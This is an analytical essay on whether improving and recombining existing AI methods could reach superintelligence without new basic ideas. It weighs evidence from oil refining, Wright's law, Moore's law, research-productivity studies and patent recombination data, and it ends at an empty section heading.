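# Can improving existing AI methods lead to superintelligence without new paradigm ideas?

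## What does it mean to reach superintelligence by refinement?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about what it would take. Some expect steady improvement of today's methods to be enough, while others think someone must first find a fundamentally different way of making AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes a milder form of this dispute, over whether more resources and better versions of existing techniques will keep progress rapid or whether that needs new research breakthroughs. This report asks whether engineers could reach superintelligence by continuing to improve and recombine existing methods, assuming that basic new ideas become rarer.

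### The methods in question

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with connections of adjustable strength between them. These strengths, called weights, are set by training, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. In training, the network turns an example into an output, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

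A large language model is a neural network for text that developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how passages from a huge body of text continue. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Almost all of these models use a network design called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, identifies which other words in a text matter for interpreting each word.

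Scaling laws describe how a model's average prediction error L falls as a power of the compute C used to train it, roughly L ∝ C^(−α). Similar laws hold for the number of weights and the amount of data. For example, if α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by only about 11 percent. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the laws are influential because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can predict the performance of an expensive model from smaller, cheaper ones. An early analysis suggested that the model should grow much faster than its training data as compute increases, but a more careful repetition found that the two should grow at the same rate.

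Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive work, but definitions differ on which human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median person. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a far more demanding standard: the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work, including tasks the median person cannot do, such as designing a chip or arguing a patent case.

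Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, with unlimited technology, they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. A system that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would fall between the two bars.

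### Refinement, spin-offs and paradigm ideas

Refinement improves a technology without changing its basic working principle. A spin-off innovation is a new use, product or combination made from existing technologies. A paradigm idea is a new working principle that replaces the basis of a technology or makes a new one possible. Engines give clear examples of all three. Better fuel injection refines the piston engine, the petrol chainsaw is a spin-off from it, and the jet engine uses a new working principle.

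The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden similarly divided creativity into combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and transforming that space. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two groups, and suggest that transformative creativity may be the hallmark of superintelligence. If so, a superintelligence would have paradigm ideas of its own. This is compatible with the thesis, which is only about how people get to such a system.

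Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current AI paradigm from shifts away from it. They describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human-made data, tuning it in several further stages, freezing its weights, and then improving its performance during use with longer reasoning, retrieved documents and tools. They count a change as an evolution if a large and active research community already works on it with frontier-scale models. Their examples include much longer context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), working memory and continual learning (learning that continues after release). A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. They mention spiking neurons, analog computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning. They expect that shifts will probably come once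 evolution reaches its limits, and they consider shifts close to impossible to forecast.

This distinction is useful but rather loose. An idea counts as an evolution if enough researchers work on it, so a paradigm shift would become an evolution if it gained enough followers, even if the idea itself stayed the same. Models of the world appear in both categories, as "explicit representations" among the possible shifts and as "internal world models" among the evolutions. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), which covers the same routes from AGI to superintelligence, classifies methods differently. It puts both new architectures and test-time search (spending extra compute on a problem while the model is in use) under "paradigm shift". One of the architectures it cites is Mamba, which avoids the heavy computation that attention requires on long texts. Genewein and colleagues classify both Mamba and test-time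 scaling as evolutions.

### Five hard cases

The transformer is the hardest case. Before 2017 the leading translation programs were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time because each internal state depends on the one before it. Many of these programs also squeezed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) before translating it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, and let the network search the source sentence for the parts relevant to each next word. They presented this soft search, called attention, as an extension of the existing design.

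Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer every position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network compares each query with all the keys, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to one. All positions go through this calculation at once, so the number of sequential steps in a layer no longer depends on sentence length, and many processors can divide the work.

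The transformer can be seen as a refinement, a spin-off or a new paradigm, depending on whether one looks at its lineage, its components or the way it processes a sentence. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper on translation software, describes it as "a natural line of investigation" once attention existed, which suggests refinement. Vaswani and colleagues note that self-attention, which relates the positions of one sequence to each other, had already been used successfully in several ways, and they also used an existing optimiser and many other existing parts. On that evidence the transformer looks like a spin-off, a new combination of known components. But to the best of their knowledge it was also the first model of its kind to rely entirely on self-attention, and it removed the part on which the field's standard models were based, which makes it look like a new paradigm.

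Mixture-of-experts models are easier to classify. They contain many sub-networks but use only a few for any given piece of text, so they can grow much larger without a matching rise in computation. The idea is older than the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues list a mixture-of-experts translator among the models that the transformer outperformed. Genewein and colleagues treat its use in today's models as a gain in efficiency within ordinary scaling, and it seems clearly to be refinement.

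Chatbots such as ChatGPT came from combining two existing techniques. Developers took a language model that could continue text and trained it by reinforcement learning, with human ratings as the reward, so that it gave answers people prefer. The network's architecture stayed the same. This closely fits the definition of a spin-off innovation, and it shows that spin-offs can matter a great deal.

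People disagree more about whether reasoning models count as refinement. These are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Here too, the ingredients already existed: pretrained transformers, reinforcement learning, and the discovery that models do better on some problems when asked to work step by step. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 demonstrated in 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce large gains, and scaling up is a very incremental method. But developers used to get a better system mainly by training a bigger one, and now they can also let the same model compute for longer on a hard problem. Genewein and colleagues describe this as a partial decoupling of intelligence from training, though they still call it an evolution.

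Continual learning is a different case because it is a problem without an agreed solution. A developer could let a model with frozen weights save notes and look them up later, or could retrain it at short intervals, and either would be refinement. The solution could also be a new learning rule that updates the weights all the time without erasing older knowledge, which might well be a paradigm idea. Genewein and colleagues have a reason to list continual learning among the evolutions, since many people work on it, but that doesn't determine how deep a change the solution will need.

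### The level of description

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, arranges AI's landmarks in an evolutionary tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017) to chatbots (2022) and reasoning models (2024). He asks which common ancestor AGI will share with present language models. He guesses that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He also places two sceptics on the tree. In his account, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

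LeCun's AGI would be a new paradigm if the starting point is language models, but a refinement if it is deep learning in general. Two people who choose different starting points could therefore agree on every engineering fact about it and still disagree about whether it counts as a refinement.

The thesis is trivially true if the ancestor is too old. If the working principle is "a neural network that adjusts its weights from data", then almost any AI we might build, including a faithful copy of the way the brain learns, refines something that existed in the 1960s. If the ancestor is too recent, such as the exact recipe of 2026, the thesis is bound to fail, because every added training stage or memory component counts as a new paradigm, and Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the recipe as it stands falls short even of AGI. The last ten years would also contain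 dozens of paradigm ideas, which contradicts the premise that such ideas are rare.

A usable definition has to fall between these extremes. Genewein and colleagues remark that the paradigm may develop more by adding components than by replacing them, and this report uses that distinction to define its terms. AI is currently based on a large network built around attention, gradient descent to set its weights, and a training signal that comes from predicting data and from rewards. A change that tunes these elements or adds to them is a refinement, or a spin-off if it combines existing technologies to achieve a new effect. A change that replaces one of them with a new principle is a paradigm idea.

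| Change | What stayed | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Neural network, gradient descent | Attention replaced recurrence | Paradigm idea, at the lower edge |
| Mixture of experts | Basic design, training method | Only part of the network works on each input | Refinement |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | Pretrained transformer | Human ratings as an additional reward | Spin-off |
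| Reasoning models | Pretrained transformer, reinforcement learning | Longer computation during use | Spin-off, then refinement through scaling |
| Continual learning | Depends on the solution | Depends on the solution | Open |

Whether the transformer counts as a paradigm idea is a close call. Counting it as one makes the thesis harder to satisfy, which seems the better way to err. To be consistent, a design like Mamba would also have to count if it completely replaced attention in language models, whatever Genewein and colleagues call it, though a hybrid that kept some attention would not.

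The rule also has a weakness, which is that additions can pile up until the original element hardly matters. Genewein and colleagues observe that the later training stages, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much compute as general pretraining, or more. The basis of AI could change in this way over some years without anyone having a paradigm idea, and that outcome would count in favour of the thesis.

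### Three possible answers

Let P be the level of capability AI reaches if refinement and spin-offs continue until they stop bringing gains. Let S be the level of superintelligence, and R the level at which AI systems can do AI research well enough to find paradigm ideas themselves. R cannot be above S, because a superintelligence would also be better than humans at research.

If P reaches S, refinement leads to superintelligence directly. Genewein and colleagues think it possible that today's paradigm evolves fairly smoothly to AGI and beyond. They also describe a variant in which each AI stays at about human level, but compute keeps growing and developers run millions of copies that each work much faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not be the step from AGI to superintelligence. The variant depends on a definition of superintelligence that a group of AIs can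 meet. It also depends on how many problems the group can divide among its members, which they leave as an open research question.

If P lies between R and S, refinement produces AI researchers, which then find the missing ideas. Genewein and colleagues raise this possibility in response to the worry that neural networks may be insufficient. They argue that even systems less capable than AGI may help accelerate the research. Superintelligence would then depend on a new paradigm idea, but no human would have had to supply it. Someone can therefore believe that present methods have deep gaps and still expect refinement to be enough. Refinement only has to reach R, provided that the later search succeeds, so much of the argument over whether language models can themselves become superintelligent is about the wrong threshold.

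How far R lies below S is uncertain. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI optimised to work within existing frameworks could bring a flood of incremental results while true paradigm shifts become rarer. If a paradigm idea takes the transformative creativity that may be the hallmark of superintelligence, R is very close to S and this middle route nearly disappears. If it mostly takes many competent experiments and the judgement to see which results matter, R could be much lower. The transformer was an obvious next step by at least one account, which is mild evidence for a lower R, though it is a single case and such steps look more obvious afterwards.

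If P falls short of R, refinement stalls. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, contributed four scenarios for 2030 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and two of them describe a stall or slowdown. In one, existing approaches hit fundamental limits and progress stops, as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960. In the other, incremental gains continue at a slower pace, as the discovery of antibiotics did after its golden era. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. None of them extends past 2030, so even if progress stops, human researchers could still find the missing idea later.

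*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a more theoretical reason to expect a stall. A language model that trains on its own output and also grades that output has no independent measure of truth, so agreement between the answers and the grades proves little. As a remedy, the paper proposes having AI systems build symbolic models, such as equations, formal proofs and simulations that a computer can run. The argument is strong when a model learns only from its own output and grades. It is much weaker when a model writes faster code and tests it on a trusted benchmark, which the paper accepts as a real signal of improvement. Developers also already train models on problems with checkable answers. However, a test can confirm in seconds that a program is faster, while a new working principle may need years of development before any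 test favours it.

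## How long can a technology improve without a new basic idea?

Engineers have often kept improving a machine or process for decades after the original idea. How far such refinement can go matters here because it has to bring AI at least to the level where AI systems can find new working principles themselves. Older technologies cannot show where that level is, but there are good records of how much refinement improved some of them and what it cost.

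### Oil refineries and rayon plants

Crude oil contains many large molecules that are of little use as motor fuel. Refiners crack them, or split them into smaller ones. They used several processes to do this between 1913 and 1955. The Burton process (1913) heated oil under pressure in batches, and workers had to stop it every day or so to clean the vessel. The Tube and Tank process (1922) ran continuously. The Houdry process (1936) added a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. In the Fluid process (1942), the catalyst was a powder that flowed almost like a liquid between two vessels, one for cracking the oil and one for burning carbon off the catalyst.

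In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) compared what refiners gained by introducing a process with what they gained by improving it afterwards. His alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and his beta phase covers all later improvement. For the end of each phase, he calculated how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital refiners needed to make enough petrol for a fixed amount of transport. The table shows his results as an index, with the early Houdry plants set to 100.

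| Process | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, new (1913) | 1,190 | 993 | 209 | 244 |
| Burton, improved (1922) | 194 | 538 | 129 | 189 |
| Tube and Tank, new (1922) | 262 | 434 | 138 | 130 |
| Tube and Tank, improved (1938) | 94 | 310 | 80 | 70 |
| Houdry, new (1938) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fluid, new (1942) | 17 | 228 | 74 | 62 |
| Fluid, partly improved (1955) | 8.5 | 76 | 54 | 93 |

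Enos concludes that inputs seem to have fallen more when refiners improved a process than when they replaced it. Refiners cut the Burton process's labour by 84 percent and its fuel by almost half in nine years of improvement. The first Tube and Tank plants saved fuel and capital but needed about a third more labour than the improved Burton plants. Refiners then cut that labour by nearly two thirds over sixteen years of improvement. The early Houdry plants used only a third as much fuel as their predecessors, but slightly more labour and much more raw material and capital. The Fluid process is a partial exception, since its first plants used about a sixth of the labour of the early Houdry plants. But Enos has no figures for the improved Houdry plants, so some of that saving may have come from improving the Houdry process.

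*Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, a later study of the same industry, found that even the Fluid process was no more profitable in 1942 than the processes refiners already had. Its later advantage came from fifty years of improvements, none of which matched the original idea.

These results support the thesis less than they seem to. Each improvement phase in Enos's data ended because a new process arrived, so nobody knows how far refiners could have improved the Burton process if nothing had replaced it. His beta phase also includes advances that refiners borrowed from other industries, and some of those may have depended on basic new ideas elsewhere. New processes also became more expensive to develop. Enos estimated that the Burton process cost $200,000 and the Fluid process more than $30 million. Refinery wages roughly quadrupled between 1915 and 1942, so the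 cost relative to wages rose nearly fortyfold.

*The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (Hollander, 1965) uses more detailed data on a narrower subject. The chemical company DuPont let Hollander talk to its staff and study cost records spanning thirty years from several of its factories that made rayon, an artificial fibre made from plant cellulose. He separated the savings due to technical change from those due to larger scale, and found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the gain in productivity. The book is best known for finding that minor technical changes together generally saved more than major ones.

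DuPont also provides a counterexample in nylon, which it began to sell in 1939. Chemists build nylon from small molecules instead of extracting it from plants, so nobody would have arrived at it by making a rayon factory more efficient. Hollander's evidence is about the cost of making an existing product, whereas the thesis requires refinement to produce abilities that no AI system has yet. Refinement can produce new abilities in some technologies, but falling costs are not enough to show that.

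### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft production. Each time the total number of aircraft built so far doubled, the labour cost per aircraft fell by about 20 percent. Economists have since found similar patterns in many other products. The general formula, known as Wright's law, is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, and b determines how fast costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), which is 0.8 if b is 0.322. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. The 1,024th unit, after ten doublings, costs about $107.

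The formula sets no limit on improvement, but each step requires total output to double, and doublings take longer and longer unless production grows. A factory that makes 1,000 units every year will have doubled its first year's total by the end of year 2, and will double it again by the end of years 4, 8 and 16. Each doubling cuts costs by a fifth but takes twice as long as the one before. For costs to fall by a fifth every year, total output has to double every year.

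It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from experience. A cheaper product sells better, so falling costs are partly a cause of rising production as well as an effect. Firms also do research and build bigger plants while they gain experience, and in a simple plot of cost against output, all of this looks like the effect of experience. The law summarizes many past trends well, but it would be risky to assume that a company could get the same savings just by making more units.

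A learning curve can flatten before it nears a technical limit. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, used data from military aircraft production to illustrate how a curve can level off, or even turn upwards, at the end of a contract, when workers move to other production lines. A change of model can interrupt the curve earlier. Such a plateau has an organisational cause and can end without a new idea.

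### S-curves and the limits of a paradigm

Other forecasters assume that every technology has a ceiling. Its performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens out, which gives a curve shaped like an S. A common version is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the time at which performance, P, reaches half the ceiling, and g sets the speed of growth. The relative growth rate is g(1 − P/K), so it is 99 percent of its maximum when performance is at 1 percent of the ceiling, 50 percent at half the ceiling, and 10 percent at 90 percent of the ceiling.

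This makes ceilings very hard to detect in advance. A technology at 1 percent of its potential grows almost exactly like one at 0.1 percent, although the first can grow only 100-fold more and the second 1,000-fold. The same problem arises when AI systems speed up AI research. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such growth into an S-shape eventually, as typically happens in finite systems, but they say nobody knows where the bend would begin.

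The Italian economist Giovanni Dosi gave an influential account of how technologies develop in *Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories* (1982). He took the word paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and used it to mean a pattern for solving certain problems with certain scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the path of ordinary problem-solving within a paradigm. Engineers progress along it by improving trade-offs, such as the one between a chip's speed and its power consumption.

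Dosi's paradigms also limit what engineers look for. Once a profession has learned which problems are worth solving and has built its tools and training around them, it tends to ignore other possibilities. This speeds up progress, but alternatives get little money and attention, so they look even less promising. Dosi thought that continuous change usually happens along a trajectory and discontinuities come with a new paradigm.

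Even if so, a new paradigm need not leave a visible jump in the data. In an example with invented numbers, methods A, B and C have ceilings of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In each period, refinement triples the ratio of what a method has achieved to what it has left to achieve, so each method follows a logistic curve. Method A exists from the start, and researchers invent B in period 1 and C in period 4.

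| Period | Method A | Method B | Method C | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 12 | – | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 36 | – | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 4 | 90 | 250 | 122 | 250 |
| 5 | 96 | 500 | 357 | 500 |
| 6 | 99 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 100 | 900 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 8 | 100 | 964 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The best available performance grows by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in every period, but this growth needed two paradigm ideas. Each new method was worse than the old one when it first appeared. Someone who saw only the last column might well conclude that refinement alone had produced the steady exponential growth.

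The example also shows a problem with dividing credit between refinement and replacement. Performance rises 500-fold in total. Refining the leading method multiplies it by 5 three times, for a factor of 125, while each of the two changes of method only doubles it. On a logarithmic scale, refinement accounts for 78 percent of the gain. But without B and C, performance would have stopped at 100, a fiftieth of its final level. So even if Enos is right that improvement saved more than replacement did, it does not follow that refiners could have managed without the replacements.

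Growth also depends on when new ideas arrive. If C had arrived three periods later, growth would have slowed to 50 percent in period 6, 20 percent in period 7 and 7 percent in period 8. A technology's past growth may have been smooth only because new ideas happened to come in time.

Real statistics have a similar gap. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation*, a blog essay on technological progress, notes that anyone can plot the falling price of solar cells, but breakthroughs are much harder to count. Every existing technology could keep improving on schedule while fewer new ones appeared.

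### Moore's law

Computer chips are the best test because they have improved so quickly and regularly. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to it for decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, as a result, compute per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar buys nearly 40 billion times as much computing after 60 years.

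For about thirty years, much of this came from shrinking the field-effect transistor, a tiny switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls the current through a channel of silicon. Modern chips consist mostly of these transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why shrinking them helped so much. If engineers divide all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage, by k, its capacitance, the amount of charge it stores per volt, also falls by a factor of k. The energy per switch depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by a factor of k³. The smaller transistor can switch k times as often, and at that rate its power consumption falls by a factor of k². Since k² as many transistors now fit into the same area, a chip of the same size produces no more heat than before.

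This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Transistors that run at very low voltages leak more current when they are off, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with the size. Heat became a serious limit, and processor speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. The number of transistors kept growing, but manufacturers had to change the transistor to shrink it further.

Manufacturers had already begun to strain the silicon crystal slightly so that current flowed through it more easily. In 2007 Intel replaced the old insulating layer under the gate, which had become only a few atoms thick, with one based on hafnium. A few years later it turned the flat channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides, which gave the gate better control of the current. Around 2019 manufacturers began large-scale production with extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength is less than a tenth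 that of the light they had used before. Air and ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machines guide it with mirrors in a vacuum.

Whether this was refinement depends on how broadly we describe the technology, as it does with AI. If the working principle is a silicon field-effect transistor printed with light, nearly everything since the 1970s was refinement. At the level of individual parts, Moore's law looks much more like the table above, with a series of new ideas that each arrived before the old method reached its limit. The switch from bipolar transistors, which many early chips used, to field-effect transistors was a larger change because the two work on different principles.

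I̶t seems fairest to count Moore's law as a success for refinement, but not for routine work.

The chip industry never had to give up its basic design, but it needed inventive changes to the parts, some of which took a long time to mature. Researchers at Hitachi described a fin-like transistor in 1989, more than twenty years before Intel sold one. Progress also slowed. In 2015, Intel's chief executive said that a new generation of chips was taking closer to two and a half years than two.

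### What the steady rate cost

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, four economists, measured the research effort behind Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

In many older theories of growth, research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year. To test this on chips, Bloom and colleagues divided the total research spending of the main semiconductor firms by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives an effective number of researchers, which rises when firms buy more research but not when only salaries go up.

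Research effort on chips grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling roughly every two years, or growing about 35 percent a year. If 18 times the effort produces the same growth, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. It declined by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years.

Critics have questioned both sides of this calculation, including its use of percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the largest processors of 2014 had several billion, so the later researchers added far more transistors per person. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that economy-wide productivity tends to grow by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If that is the natural pattern, percentage growth per researcher should fall even if research has not got worse. For AI, however, percentages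 are the more useful measure, because the scaling laws work in multiples of compute, and a billion extra transistors matter much less to someone who already has a trillion.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is less certain. Semiconductor firms also spend research money on new products, lower power consumption and reliability, so some of the increase may have had little to do with density. But a count of chip firms can also miss research by universities and manufacturing equipment makers. Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions of research effort and found a large decline in productivity with all of them, so the direction seems solid even if the exact figure is not.

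Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu accept the decline but explain it differently. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, they argue that average ability falls as a research profession expands, because the most talented people tend to be in it already. If so, part of the apparent decline comes from a drop in researchers' average ability rather than from ideas getting harder to find, though firms would still have had to pay for the extra people. The distinction matters more if AI systems do the research, since a copy of a good AI researcher is as able as the original.

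*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort and colleagues, is a more recent challenge. They followed the patents of American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. They suspect that other forces have held back economic growth. This is a serious objection to conclusions about the whole economy, but a weaker one to the chip result, because Bloom and colleagues measured the improvement of chips directly. A patent does not represent a fixed amount of improvement, so firms could easily need more and more patents for each doubling.

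The 18-fold increase also does not prove that firms needed all those researchers. The chip market grew enormously, and rivals may have spent more to compete for it, often on the same problems. But for many years the industry planned its work around a shared roadmap that set targets for each generation of chips. Companies that spend more and more to maintain a fixed pace probably need much of that money.

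Suppose the decline is real and happened because each doubling made the next one harder. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but each later one would have taken about 14 percent longer than the last. By this rough calculation, chips would have gone through about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21, and the next would have taken nearly eight years. Density would have risen roughly a thousandfold instead of two- or three-millionfold.

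These figures suggest that Moore's law kept its steady rate only because research effort grew. Enos's development costs and the arithmetic of Wright's law also suggest that steady improvement takes growing effort. Progress would have continued even with constant effort, and a thousandfold improvement might be enough for a technology that is already close to its goal. If AI is still far from superintelligence, the thesis requires research effort, by people or machines, to keep growing, and present methods to have enough room for improvement for that effort to succeed.

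## Does invention keep its pace while basic ideas become rarer?

The histories of oil refining and computer chips each follow one technology. Patents cover thousands, so they allow a broader test of whether invention can keep going when basic ideas become rarer.

### Building blocks and combinations

US patent examiners give every patented invention one or more technology codes that describe what is new about it. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin (about −243 °C) for measuring or testing. If no existing code fits, the examiners create one and add it to older patents that contain the same technology. The system has about 161,000 codes in 474 broader classes.

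In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each code as a building block. An inventor can introduce a new block, combine existing blocks in a new way, or reuse a combination that someone has already patented. Suppose the first five patents have the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E. They contain five different codes but only four different combinations (counting a single code as a combination), because the third patent reuses AB.

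Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially at a similar pace. New codes then became much rarer, while patents and combinations kept growing together. About 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination, a share that hardly changed in almost 200 years. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors work almost entirely by combining existing technologies, and that an occasional new technology is enough to sustain invention.

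Reused combinations correspond roughly to refinement, new combinations to spin-offs, and new codes to basic ideas. If this comparison is right, something like the thesis's premise has held for 140 years, and invention has kept its pace.

But patent codes are a crude measure of basic ideas. A patent can cover only one invention, so an engineer can patent the parts of a jet engine but not the engine as a whole. Few inventions are better examples of a basic idea than recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Yet its patent has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class, which makes it look mostly like a combination of closely related technologies.

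The dates are a bigger problem. Examiners keep reclassifying old patents, so the current records often place a technology long before anyone recognised it as a separate field. The patent office created a class for nanotechnology in 2004, but the earliest patent now in it dates from 1975. In *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, Lafond and Kim (2017) applied the current system to old patents. Most classes seemed to appear in the nineteenth century, and then growth slowed. When they instead used old manuals and reports to count the classes that existed at the time, they found steady growth of about 2.4 classes a year.

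Lafond and Kim counted only the main classes, so they haven't directly refuted a result about the much finer codes. They also found almost no new classes for the most recent two million patents, perhaps because the patent office was about to switch to a different system. Still, the same backdating affects the codes and probably exaggerates the slowdown after 1870.

A weaker version of the finding holds even in the historical count, where the number of patents grew much faster than the number of classes. On Lafond and Kim's fitted curve, each doubling of the total number of patents came with only about 30 percent more classes. New classes therefore became rarer as a share of all invention, while their number per year stayed about the same.

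### Why combinations are plentiful

The economist Martin Weitzman had already explained in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) why inventors might need few new building blocks. He compares invention to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. With n varieties, the station can make n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, which is 45 for 10 varieties and 190 for 20. Doubling the number of varieties roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The number of possible groups of three grows even faster, from 120 to 1,140. Each successful cross can also become a parent of further crosses.

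Suppose the station starts with 20 varieties, never tests the same pair twice, and finds that one cross in ten gives a useful new variety. The table shows how many varieties it would have, depending on how many crosses it can test.

| Season | No limit on tests | 190 tests every season | 190 tests at first, doubling every season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 94 | 58 | 77 |
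| 3 | 457 | 77 | 153 |

With unlimited tests, the collection soon grows explosively. With only 190 tests, the station gains just 19 varieties a season, however many promising crosses are waiting. If its testing capacity doubles every season, the collection roughly doubles too. Weitzman likewise concludes from his model that growth ultimately depends less on our ability to generate new ideas than on our ability to process them into usable form.

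Inventors have plenty of combinations left. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs and 700 trillion groups of three, whereas the US has granted only around 10 million patents. Youn and colleagues point out that even though new codes became rarer, this gap has widened over time because inventions now combine more codes on average.

But most of the untried combinations are probably worthless, like Youn and colleagues' example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. They also note that inventors can't be choosing at random, because random choices would almost never repeat a combination, and inventors do so 40 percent of the time. Choosing selectively makes the search far more efficient than one would expect from the raw numbers. It also means that inventors have probably tried many of the most promising combinations already, so the rest may be much worse on average.

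Even if inventors hadn't picked out the best ones, a huge increase in the number of combinations might bring only a modest gain. Suppose the value of a combination follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so very high values are possible but rare. The best of N combinations then has an average value of about ln N + 0.58, which is 7.5 for a thousand combinations and 14.4 for a million. Testing a thousand times as many combinations therefore makes the best one only about twice as good. If inventors can test only a thousand, the best one they find will have an average value of 7.5 whether they have a million or a trillion to choose from.

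The same formula implies a limit on the value of what can be made from a fixed stock of parts. If we count combinations of every size, n parts allow about 2ⁿ of them, so the best is worth roughly 0.69n. Doubling the number of parts squares the number of combinations but only about doubles the value of the best one. Inventors can partly escape this limit by using finished inventions as new parts. The result also depends heavily on how value is distributed among combinations, which nobody knows for technology in general. If extremely valuable combinations are more common than assumed here, the best one improves much faster.

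*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) gives more direct evidence on value from patented anti-allergy drugs. Their building blocks are functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs were new combinations of groups that chemists had used before, and 13 percent introduced a new group. The share with a new group fell over time, but among the drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group were worth more. Their patents raised the company's share price more and received more citations.

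Teng also built an economic model of this market, in which growth continues even as new functional groups become rarer. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80 percent in the short run and eventually to zero. This supports the thesis, but not very strongly, because in models of this type each new product usually improves on the old one by a similar amount, so the lasting value of recombination is partly assumed. The data also leave out biologics, which are large protein-based medicines such as antibodies. Biologics are arguably the biggest change of principle in the modern drug industry, and rearranging the functional groups in allergy pills would not have led to them.

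### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

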